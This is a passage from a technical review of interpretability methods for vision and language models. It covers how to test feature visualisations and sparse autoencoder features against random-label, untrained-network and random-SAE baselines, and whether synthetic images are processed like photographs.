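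Visualised features are also harder to compare than saliency maps. Saliency maps for one photograph line up with each other, but two searches on the same trained unit may put a wheel in different places, so SSIM could be low even though the content is the same. A smoothing prior, by contrast, makes unrelated pictures more alike. The similarity between the trained and randomised pictures therefore needs to be compared with both the similarity between repeated searches on the trained unit and the similarity between pictures of different trained units.

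A picture can also pass the test without showing anything learned. For example, the unconstrained picture of a single weighted sum reproduces the weights, even random ones, so it changes completely when they do. Passing the test shows that the picture depends on the weights, but a separate comparison is needed to show that their structure came from training.

### False labels

A network can memorise random labels, but it cannot learn from them which features distinguish dogs from other classes. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that the first layer of a network trained this way still picks up regularities in the images.

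Maennel and colleagues proved that after training on random labels, the weights have the same principal components as the data. Principal components are the independent patterns along which a set of image patches varies. For example, if a patch has two pixels with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, one component is their shared brightness, with 1.9 times the variance of a single pixel, and the other is the difference between them, with 0.1 times that variance. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction.

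Flipping the sign of one component leaves such data statistically unchanged, and the random labels, starting weights and training procedure don't favour either sign. By symmetry, the trained weights must be equally likely to have either sign along each component, so on average the components are uncorrelated in the weights too. But the weights can vary more along one component than another. If the variance of the weights for the two pixels is three times as large along shared brightness as along the difference, the two weights have a correlation of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, which makes the filters look smoother than random static.

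The researchers checked this on 70 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The main components of the networks' 4,480 first-layer filters closely resembled those of the image patches, although the resemblance was not obvious in individual filters. A small network trained on true labels showed the same resemblance, probably because a 3×3-pixel patch contains almost no information about what the photograph shows.

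A smooth or edge-like filter in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the network learned anything from the labels. The filter can still be learned structure, because training produced it, but it may reflect only how neighbouring pixels vary together.

Maennel and colleagues reproduced much of the benefit without training on random labels. They calculated filters for three layers from the principal components of each layer's input, then trained the network on true labels. After 1,000 steps, accuracy on the training images was 68%, compared with 58% from an ordinary random start. On new images it was 56%, compared with 53%.

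In later layers, however, training on random labels in some settings left many units active for very few new images. These units may respond to memorised training images, so the training images that activate them most could look striking without revealing a general preference. Taking dataset examples from photographs the network never saw would help to detect this.

### Training on artificial images

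In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on noise images, without any photographs. These images had more structure than television static. Some consisted of overlapping random shapes, some matched the balance of coarse and fine detail in photographs, and others were generated by a network with random weights. The training used no labels and taught the encoders to produce similar activations for two crops of the same image and different activations for crops of different images.

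They then used the *Feature Visualization* recipe to make synthetic images for units in the third and fifth convolutional layers. The pictures looked varied and complex rather than noise-like, and they also reflected the training images. An encoder trained only on upright squares responded only to patterns aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes.

The encoders had learned something useful for real photographs too. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of several ResNet-50 encoders and measured its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

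| Images used to train the encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Overlapping random shapes | 20.0% |
| Synthetic images from a network trained on such shapes | 28.5% |
| Images with the spectrum, colours and textures typical of photographs | 35.3% |
| Images from a random generator with oriented patterns | 38.1% |
| A mixture of these four kinds | 40.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

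The third row uses feature visualisations as training data. They came from a network trained on shapes and no photographs, yet the encoder learned more from them than from those shapes.

Intricate pictures therefore don't show that an encoder has learned about real objects. If encoders trained on artificial images often contain units with stripes like those of unit 212, there is much less reason to think that unit 212 learned its stripes from printed pages. This comparison needs a score, however, because Baradad and colleagues assessed the pictures only by looking at them.

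### Are single units special?

Even when the content of a picture clearly comes from training, it may not be specific to the unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using random directions in networks trained on handwritten digits and in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They multiplied each unit's activation in a layer by a random number, added up the products and ranked new images by the total.

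The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common, such as a rounded stroke at the top of a digit, as those for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer's activations as a whole carry meaning, rather than individual units. But they judged the similarity by eye, and images selected for ranking at the top tend to look alike.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same idea with a score. Their labels cover 1,197 concepts. A unit's active area is the 0.5% of image positions with the highest activation, and its match with a concept's area is:

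IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this value exceeded 0.04. That threshold is much easier to reach for small concepts. If lamps cover 0.5% of the labelled area, about 8% of the unit's active area must fall on lamps, whereas if sky covers 10%, about 81% must fall on sky. The raw number of detectors is therefore hard to interpret, but comparing single units with random directions under the same rule is more informative.

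Bau and colleagues made that comparison by rotating the axes of a layer with 256 units. A rotation replaces the units with new mixtures of them while preserving all distances between activations. For example, if a layer had only two units, one for dogs and one for wheels, a 45-degree rotation would give one unit that rises with both and another that rises with wheels and falls with dogs. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can classify images just as well as before.

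In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, a random rotation left the layer with detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. This is strong evidence that training had aligned some recognisable content with individual units. Olah and colleagues' finding that random directions look interpretable less often than units do supports the same conclusion.

The 80% drop is in the number of distinct concepts matched. The number of units with a match may have fallen by less, because several rotated units could have matched the same concept. Some concepts still had matching units after rotation, so a match for one unit does not prove that the unit is special. A researcher could compare the unit's IoU with the best IoU among units in many random rotations of the same layer.

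Both studies' findings can be true. In a random mixture of 256 units, the largest weight is typically almost three times the usual size. If the unit with that weight sometimes has very high activations, the images that activate it most can also be the mixture's top few images. Across the top 0.5% of positions, a much larger sample, other units contribute more and the mixture is harder to match with one concept. Szegedy and colleagues showed that coherent top images are weak evidence that a unit is special, but Bau and colleagues' result contradicts their broader claim that single units are no different from random mixtures.

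In a transformer, single entries may be more meaningful in some vectors than in others. A query and a key affect the output through their dot product, which stays the same if both are rotated in the same way. Training therefore does little to align content with single entries, which may help explain the noise-like pictures that Ghiasi and colleagues got from keys and queries. Inside the feed-forward layer, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. A rotation there would change the computation, so single entries are more likely to be meaningful.

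### Watching structure appear during training

Earlier checkpoints show when structure appears. In Bau and colleagues' network, detectors for objects and their parts began to emerge after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, just over one pass through the training set. They found no sign that units started as texture detectors and later became object detectors. Three further runs from different random starts ended with similar numbers of detectors.

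*Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale* (2023) used activation maximisation throughout training to make more than a million synthetic images for units in convolutional networks trained without labels, either with or without random colour changes to the training images. With colour changes, the features in later layers kept becoming more diverse. Without them, early features were more diverse but later ones developed less. Comparing two networks that differ in one training choice makes it easier to see what training contributed to the images, because activation maximisation affects both sets.

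Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, studied a small vision transformer over 300 epochs of training on ImageNet. They examined the list of 192 numbers that the network uses to classify the whole image. At each layer and checkpoint, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder to rewrite this list as 960 features, about 32 of which were active for a typical image.

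To follow a feature, they ranked images by its activation and looked for similar rankings at other layers and checkpoints. They applied the original autoencoder there, also searched the separately trained autoencoders for the best match, and kept the higher correlation. Most movement between layers happened early in training and was towards earlier layers, by up to about 2.5 layers on average. Features from deeper layers settled sooner.

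The features also became more closely tied to ImageNet's classes. A feature counted as class-specific if its activation for one class was more than twice that for any other. Of the features examined, 70 of 825 (8%) were class-specific at epoch 1, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) at epoch 300. This change in the same measure during training is better evidence of learning than a clear picture from the final network.

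The paths between layers are less certain. Järve and colleagues set each feature's threshold at half its highest correlation elsewhere. If that maximum is only 0.1, anything above 0.05 counts as part of the feature's path, so a feature with no good match can still appear to move. They also used only one training run per dataset, and other random starts could give different paths.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

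These controls test different things, and a researcher has to decide which test matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general way to decide, which treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data. The estimate may be wrong, and other explanations may fit the data equally well.

In this account, an explanation *e* is a simplified model that predicts answers to questions about the network. The researcher specifies which questions matter and how often each arises (μ), which explanations are allowed (*E*) and how to measure errors (*D*). The quality of an explanation is its average error:

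*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* from μ of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

For unit 212, each question could be how strongly a particular image activates the unit. The allowed explanations could include "stripes" and "scanned pages", and the error could be the squared difference between predicted and actual activation. Suppose every striped image in the test collection is a scan and every scan is striped. Both explanations then have the same average error, however many such images the researcher tests. The paper calls this non-identifiability. Photographs of striped shirts would separate the two explanations, because only "stripes" predicts a strong response to them.

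Researchers can measure one thing and claim another, for instance by treating accurate predictions of a unit's responses as evidence of learning. An explicit null model helps to catch this mistake. Uncertainty from a small sample is a different problem, which more images of the same kind can reduce.

An experiment on the language model Pythia-160M shows why the choice of null model matters. Researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. Predictions from the input to the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept these input representations but randomised all later layers, predictions from the end of the network still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, but a comparison with random guessing would have given them credit for information already in the input.

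One objection is that each network implements a particular algorithm, so researchers should look for the true explanation instead of the one that best suits their questions. The paper argues that the evidence must still single out that algorithm. Researchers can also choose questions, or a null model, that favour their preferred explanation. The paper says they should report the choice, which lets readers object but does not strengthen a weak comparison.

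### Faces from a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent's work on brain regions shows the uses and limits of a comparison with noise. They used TRIBE v2, which predicts the brain activity that a scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Its visual input comes from two layers of V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision transformer trained on video. They searched for greyscale images that raised the predicted activity in one region relative to the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on strong waves in the image.

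Bladon and Bent did this for seven regions, with five random starts each. Images for early visual areas contained edges and curves, which became larger from V1 to V4. Images for the motion area contained streaks, and those for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Images for an area that responds to places contained parallel lines, which they declined to interpret as buildings or scenes.

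The restarts check whether a result depends on one starting image. The search used the same settings for every region and produced no faces for V1, which helps to rule out the search as the source of the faces. A brain atlas fixed the face area's location in advance, whereas the face units in untrained networks were chosen as the most face-like of thousands of candidates.

The noise baseline is a weaker control. Bladon and Bent fed five random-noise images to the same trained model and got an average predicted activity of −0.02 in the face area, compared with 0.34 for the best optimised image. But the search is designed to raise predicted activity, so a successful search would beat noise even in an untrained model. The comparison therefore shows that the search worked, but it doesn't establish that training gave the model a preference for faces.

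The full paper reports no untrained or re-randomised network. Keeping V-JEPA 2 and replacing TRIBE v2's learned weights with random ones would show whether arbitrary mixtures of learned video features also produce faces. Randomising V-JEPA 2 and keeping TRIBE v2 would test how much the images depend on features learned from video. The researchers also knew which region each image was for. Viewers who didn't know could try to match the seven sets of images to the seven regions. Random guessing would get all seven right only once in 5,040 attempts on average.

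Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five original face panels with the clearest face their method had produced, as they state in the caption, and they recommend choosing representative images by inspection. For a fair comparison, a control network would need the same number of attempts and the same selection. If each search had a 10% chance of producing something face-like by accident, the best of 20 would look like a face 88% of the time. Four unselected searches would all produce something face-like by accident only once in 10,000 times, so the four original panels are much stronger evidence than the clearest one.

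## Sparse autoencoder features against random baselines

Training aligns some recognisable content with single units, as the rotation test showed, but many units still respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. They train the SAE on the activations of one layer of a trained encoder, and it rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large set. A feature is one of these directions together with its value, which measures how strongly the direction is present in a patch or image. Researchers usually visualise a feature by showing the images or patches where its value is highest.

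A sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts a second trained network between the viewer and the encoder. If the images that most strongly activate an SAE feature are striped, the stripes could come from the encoder's training, from the SAE's training, or from regularities in the photographs that neither network had to learn.

### How an SAE rewrites activations

Let *x* be the list of *n* activations for one patch. The SAE first computes *m* feature values, where *m* is usually several times *n*, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

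*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Researchers call the first step the SAE's encoder, which is separate from the vision encoder under study, and the second step its decoder. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average of

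‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (sum of the values in *z*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most feature values to 0, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a layer has only two entries but represents fur as (0.5, 0.87), wheels as (0.5, −0.87) and sky as (−1, 0). The first entry rises with both fur and wheels, so its picture would mix them. An image with fur at strength 2 gives *x* = (1, 1.74). If the SAE uses these three directions in both tables and its constants are 0, the weighted sums are 2 for fur, −1 for wheels and −1 for sky. ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 1.74). The SAE has separate features for fur and wheels, although the layer has no unit for either.

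The values 3, 1 and 1 would give the same reconstruction, because the three directions add up to zero. Only the penalty favours the simpler answer, which adds 2λ to the loss instead of 5λ. The method also depends on few things being present at once. For example, with fur and wheels both at strength 2, the SAE returns (1, 0) instead of (2, 0).

Some SAEs, such as TopK SAEs, replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the *k* largest feature values for each patch and setting the rest to 0. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses TopK SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers, and criticises most earlier vision studies for focusing on late layers and relying on pictures. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that top images explain a feature well only when the feature occupies a small part of the image. Järve and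 colleagues treat features only as candidates, because features can change between training runs, split into related features or mix several things.

### Randomising the network or the SAE

A random baseline can replace either the network that supplies the activations or the SAE that rewrites them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE, and added a small test on CLIP. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared trained SAEs that started from different random weights. Most of the evidence comes from language models:

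| Study | Network studied | What is random | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Language models (Pythia) | The network's weights | Whether features score better if the network was trained |
| Korznikov and colleagues, main test | Language models (Gemma 2, Llama 3) | The SAE's encoder or decoder | Whether features score better if that part of the SAE was trained |
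| Korznikov and colleagues, CLIP test | Vision encoder | The whole SAE | Whether training the SAE gives clearer pictures |
| Li | Vision encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP) | The SAE's starting weights | Whether separately trained SAEs find features that do the same thing |

### Features from untrained language models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers called an embedding for each one. The researchers trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

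- the trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight table
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model at its original starting weights
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared

Another language model wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE, based on example texts. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on most measures of reconstruction. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

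The redrawn models resembled the trained model more closely than the models at their original starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing keeps the sizes of the trained weights. A baseline can therefore contain some effects of training even when every weight is random.

Features in the trained and randomised models did differ in how widely their activation was spread across tokens, which the researchers measured using entropy. A feature active only on the word "file" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it was lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

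Defenders of SAEs emphasised this point in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They blamed the score rather than the SAEs, because a feature that is active on a single word is the easiest kind to describe and predict. One commenter noted that all three sampled features from random models in the paper's appendix were single-word features. The commenter also quoted a 2023 control in which researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. The researchers found many single-word features but could make little sense of the others.

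This is a good defence of SAEs, but making it means accepting that a high score is not evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues claim nothing stronger, and they accept that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. In vision, the counterpart of a single-word feature might be a feature for a plain colour or a simple texture. Units in the untrained ResNet-50 depended heavily on colour, so SAE features from an untrained vision encoder could easily have matching top images too.

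### Why random networks have sparse features

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. Random networks may preserve sparse structure in their input, or they may create it.

A network could preserve sparse structure in its input even if its weights are random. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where only a few values in *z* are above 0. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same *z*. In the fur example, doubling the first entry moves fur from (0.5, 0.87) to (1, 0.87). An image that contains only fur still lies along a single direction, and an SAE trained on the new activations can find it. The argument is exact only for layers without a rule such as ReLU, but the researchers drew an example in which a small network with such a rule also preserved the structure.

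Heap and colleagues tested the second explanation by training SAEs on artificial data before and after it passed through an untrained two-layer network. One dataset had sparse structure and the other was random numbers from a bell curve. Before the network, SAEs needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the structured data than the random data with the same error. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the untrained network's output is fairly sparse whatever its input. In another test, both word embeddings and random numbers with the same mean and variance became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. They leave open which explanation matters more in full-sized models.

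Photographs contain a lot of structure that an untrained vision encoder can preserve. As Heap and colleagues recount, Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that sparse coding could explain the response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. An SAE might therefore find edge-like features even if the vision encoder had learned nothing.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether SAEs can recover known features from synthetic data. They made each list of 100 numbers by adding up about 20 random directions from a set of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each and counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

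When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of autoencoder recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the data. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered three of the 3,200 directions.

The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity in this data, so an SAE can reconstruct much of it while missing most of the features.

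For real language models the true features are unknown, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random ones. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values and trained everything else. The second let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third kept its encoder weights fixed and trained the thresholds and the decoder. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The concept test measures how well a single feature can identify something such as the language of a text. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact about a subject while leaving other facts unchanged.

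| SAE | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| SAE's encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features of each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder was kept near its random starting values scored 0.87 according to the paper's abstract, or 0.88 in its results section.

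The abstract's conclusion that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is based on the best baseline for each test. The baseline that scored 0.69 on the concept test scored only 0.55 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on editing, because it would fail to change the target fact but leave the others intact. Across the layers and models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the concept test and 20 of 30 on editing.

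The tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a similar concept test repeatedly on another SAE for the same layer of Gemma and found that the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. Chanin also found that two other common scores fell as SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one by those scores.

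The best-scoring baseline SAE is less random than it sounds, because its decoder could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to 0.31, yet the scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 on the concept test and from 0.73 to 0.68 on editing. This is better evidence that an SAE can score well on these tests without well-learned directions.

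For images, the baseline with a fixed encoder matters most, because the SAE's encoder determines which images activate a feature, so a random decoder does not make a feature's top images random. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Some random features are easy to describe, but far fewer than the comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 suggests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs.

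### The test on CLIP

The vision test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is much smaller. Korznikov and colleagues took existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32. For each one, they built another SAE of the same design and left all its weights random and untrained. CLIP kept its trained weights.

They chose features from each SAE that were active less than 0.1% of the time. They then showed ImageNet photographs from the top, 75th percentile, middle and 25th percentile of each feature's ranking.

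Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer single theme than features from the random SAEs. Many trained features in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the difference was not always sharp. They do not report scores or say how many features looked clear. A viewer who knows which pictures come from the trained SAE may also find more meaning in them.

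Choosing rare features could also have affected the results for both random and trained features. If a random feature's weighted sum follows a normal distribution, its mean must be at least 3.1 standard deviations below 0 for the sum to be above 0 less than 0.1% of the time. Such a feature is active only for the most extreme images, which tend to look alike. Rare features may be the worst ones for judging trained SAEs, since SAEs mostly missed the rare directions in the artificial data.

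If the pictures for the SAE features and the random features matched perfectly, it would mean that training the SAE had not made the pictures clearer. It would not show that CLIP had learned nothing, because each random feature is a random mixture of trained activations, and earlier studies found that such mixtures can have coherent top images. To find out whether the pictures depend on CLIP's training, researchers would have to train SAEs on an untrained copy of CLIP, as Heap and colleagues did with language models.

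A stronger version of the CLIP test would mix the two sets of pictures and hide which SAE each came from. If viewers found a single theme in 60 of 100 trained features and 40 of 100 random ones, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 tests.

### Scores for a single meaning

A numerical score could replace judging by eye, but it needs a baseline too. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. A separate image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity between these lists over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

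For example, suppose two dog photographs each activate a feature at 1 and a car photograph activates it at 0.5. If a pair's weight is the product of its activations, the pair of dogs has weight 1 and each dog–car pair has weight 0.5. If the similarity is 0.8 between the dogs and 0.2 between each dog and the car, the score is the weighted average, (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

The result depends heavily on which encoder is used to measure similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, scored SAEs using CLIP, BLIP2 (another image-text model) and DINOv3. CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, seemingly because CLIP gives all images fairly similar embeddings. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3.

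A feature that responded to images at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. A simple correction is to subtract this baseline from the score and divide by 1 minus the baseline. A CLIP score of 0.60 then becomes (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17, while a DINOv3 score of 0.30 becomes 0.25, so the DINOv3 result is stronger even though its raw score is lower.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. It compares two images by the SAE features they activate, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. If one image activates features 1 to 4 and another activates 3 to 6, their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. For DINOv3, this score and the older one ranked features similarly, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. The new score also rises when things merely occur together, such as wings and beaks. An untrained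 encoder could produce equally consistent groups of features, so neither score can show that a feature was learned unless the trained encoder's scores are compared with those of an untrained one.

### Do separately trained SAEs agree?

If a feature comes from the vision encoder rather than from one run of the SAE, an SAE trained from different random starting weights should contain it too. Researchers usually check this by pairing each feature with the one in the other SAE whose direction is most similar. Li tested whether the paired features also do the same thing.

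For each setting, Li trained five SAEs on activations from the same 4,000 photographs and sampled 128 features from each. Pairing every sampled feature with its match in the other four SAEs gave 2,560 pairs. Li then removed a feature by subtracting its contribution from every patch, ran the rest of the vision encoder and recorded the change in its output, δ. Removing the matched feature instead gave a change δ′. The error is

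ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

added up over 500 images that had not trained the SAEs. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A matched feature that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

For layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2. The last setting used SAEs with 3,072 features, half as many as the others. With 6,144 features on the same DINOv2 layer, which Li used to develop the test, only 41% passed. Agreement therefore depends on the size of the SAE as well as on the vision encoder.

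Similar directions were not enough. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. Li explains why with the error at the layer where the removal takes place:

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, ρ measures how well their values agree across patches, and *r* is the ratio of the features' overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are the same but ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4 and the pair fails at that layer. Such features would add the same direction to different parts of images, and their top patches could also look different.

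Li used several controls:

| Second feature in the pair | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| From an SAE with fixed random decoder directions | 0 of 3,200 in each of three settings |
| From an SAE trained on random numbers with the same variances and correlations as the real activations | 0 of 2,560 for SigLIP; 1 of 2,560 for DINOv2 layer 11 |
| The match of a different feature | 0 of 4,608 in total |

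Random decoder directions had almost no chance of passing. The activations have 768 entries, and the best match for a feature among 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. Even if ρ were 1 and the strengths were ideal, the error at the layer would be 1 − 0.14², or about 0.98. The SAEs trained on random numbers are a harder test because their directions could adapt to the correlations in the activations. Their results show that those correlations alone do not produce the agreement.

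A feature that passes is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one SAE's starting weights. Of the 640 features sampled in each setting, between 50 and 368 passed with all four other SAEs. But none of these controls changes the vision encoder, and all five SAEs were trained on the same photographs with the same recipe, so features caused by what the SAEs share can recur in all of them. For example, zeros at the border of an image may give the outer patches unusual activations, and every SAE could then learn a feature for them. An untrained encoder may also preserve sparse structure from the photographs that separately trained SAEs could each learn.

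Agreement between SAEs also doesn't establish what a feature means. Li tried to name features using outlines of labelled objects, but more than nine in ten got no name, leaving too few named features to test whether matched features share a meaning. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because one SAE might divide dogs by breed and another by pose, and both divisions could reflect something the vision encoder learned.

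Repeating Li's test on an untrained copy of DINOv2 would show how much of the agreement depends on the encoder's training. If 41% of pairs also passed in the untrained copy, the 41% in the trained network would not be evidence of learning.

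## Whether synthetic images are processed like photographs

A control network can show that a unit's response depends on training, but the unit's synthetic image may still raise its activation in a way that photographs do not. A classifier's "cat" output, for example, is a weighted sum of hundreds of units in the layer before it. The search that produces the synthetic image can raise that sum by activating a combination of units that no photograph of a cat would activate together. The image would then be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats, even though the network learned every weight involved.

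*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect this and proves a limit on what anyone can infer from the image that activates a unit most.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses a classifier's output units because researchers know which class each one should detect. If photographs of cats activate units for paws and whiskers in the middle of the network, a good synthetic image for "cat" should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes at random and used the *Feature Visualization* method to make ten synthetic images for each class from InceptionV1. They compared the activations from these images in every layer with those from correctly classified photographs of the same class.

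Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two images rank all the values in a layer in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Any two photographs can produce somewhat similar activations, so the raw correlation needs two baselines. Let *w* be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, *d* the average between photographs of different classes, and *s* the average between synthetic images and photographs of their class. The scaled similarity is

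(*s* − *d*)/(*w* − *d*)

For example, if *w* is 0.4, *d* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.25, the scaled similarity is 0.25. A value of 1 means the synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means the synthetic images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, meaning that the synthetic "cat" was no closer to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures showed the same pattern.

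Some of the rise in similarity in late layers is unavoidable. The search produces images that raise the "cat" output, as photographs of cats do, so the activations just before the output have to become more alike. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers may have arisen in different ways.

The low values in the earliest layers are also weak evidence. Edges and colours reveal little about an image's class, so *w* and *d* can be almost equal there. If *w* is 0.21 and *d* is 0.20, an error of 0.005 in *s* changes the scaled similarity by 0.5. The researchers dropped layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers. Even so, they too relied more on the middle layers, whose units respond to parts of objects.

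Even in the middle layers, some of the gap may come from layout. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, and the correlation compares them position by position. If a whisker channel is active on the left in one image and on the right in another, the two images count as different. Photographs of cats vary in layout too, but most show one cat, whereas synthetic images often repeat parts of the object across the whole image. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

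The network might also process synthetic images differently from photographs only because they are unfamiliar. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO has only photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same class from either collection much more similarly than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of its class.

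An unfamiliar subject therefore cannot explain the result, but unfamiliar colours and textures still could, because NINCO contains only photographs. A better test of that explanation would be to give photographs of cats the colours and fine patterns of synthetic images, then measure how far their similarity falls.

Some mismatch is expected because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, activation maximisation looks for the peak of a distribution rather than typical samples. Huszár's grey square is an extreme case.

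### What this implies for units in the middle layers

All the synthetic images in this check were made for output units. The low similarity in the middle layers shows that an image made for "cat" does not produce the usual middle-layer activations for cats, but this doesn't mean that an image made for a middle-layer unit misrepresents that unit. The search for such an image involves fewer layers, which might leave less room for unusual combinations, but the study did not test this.

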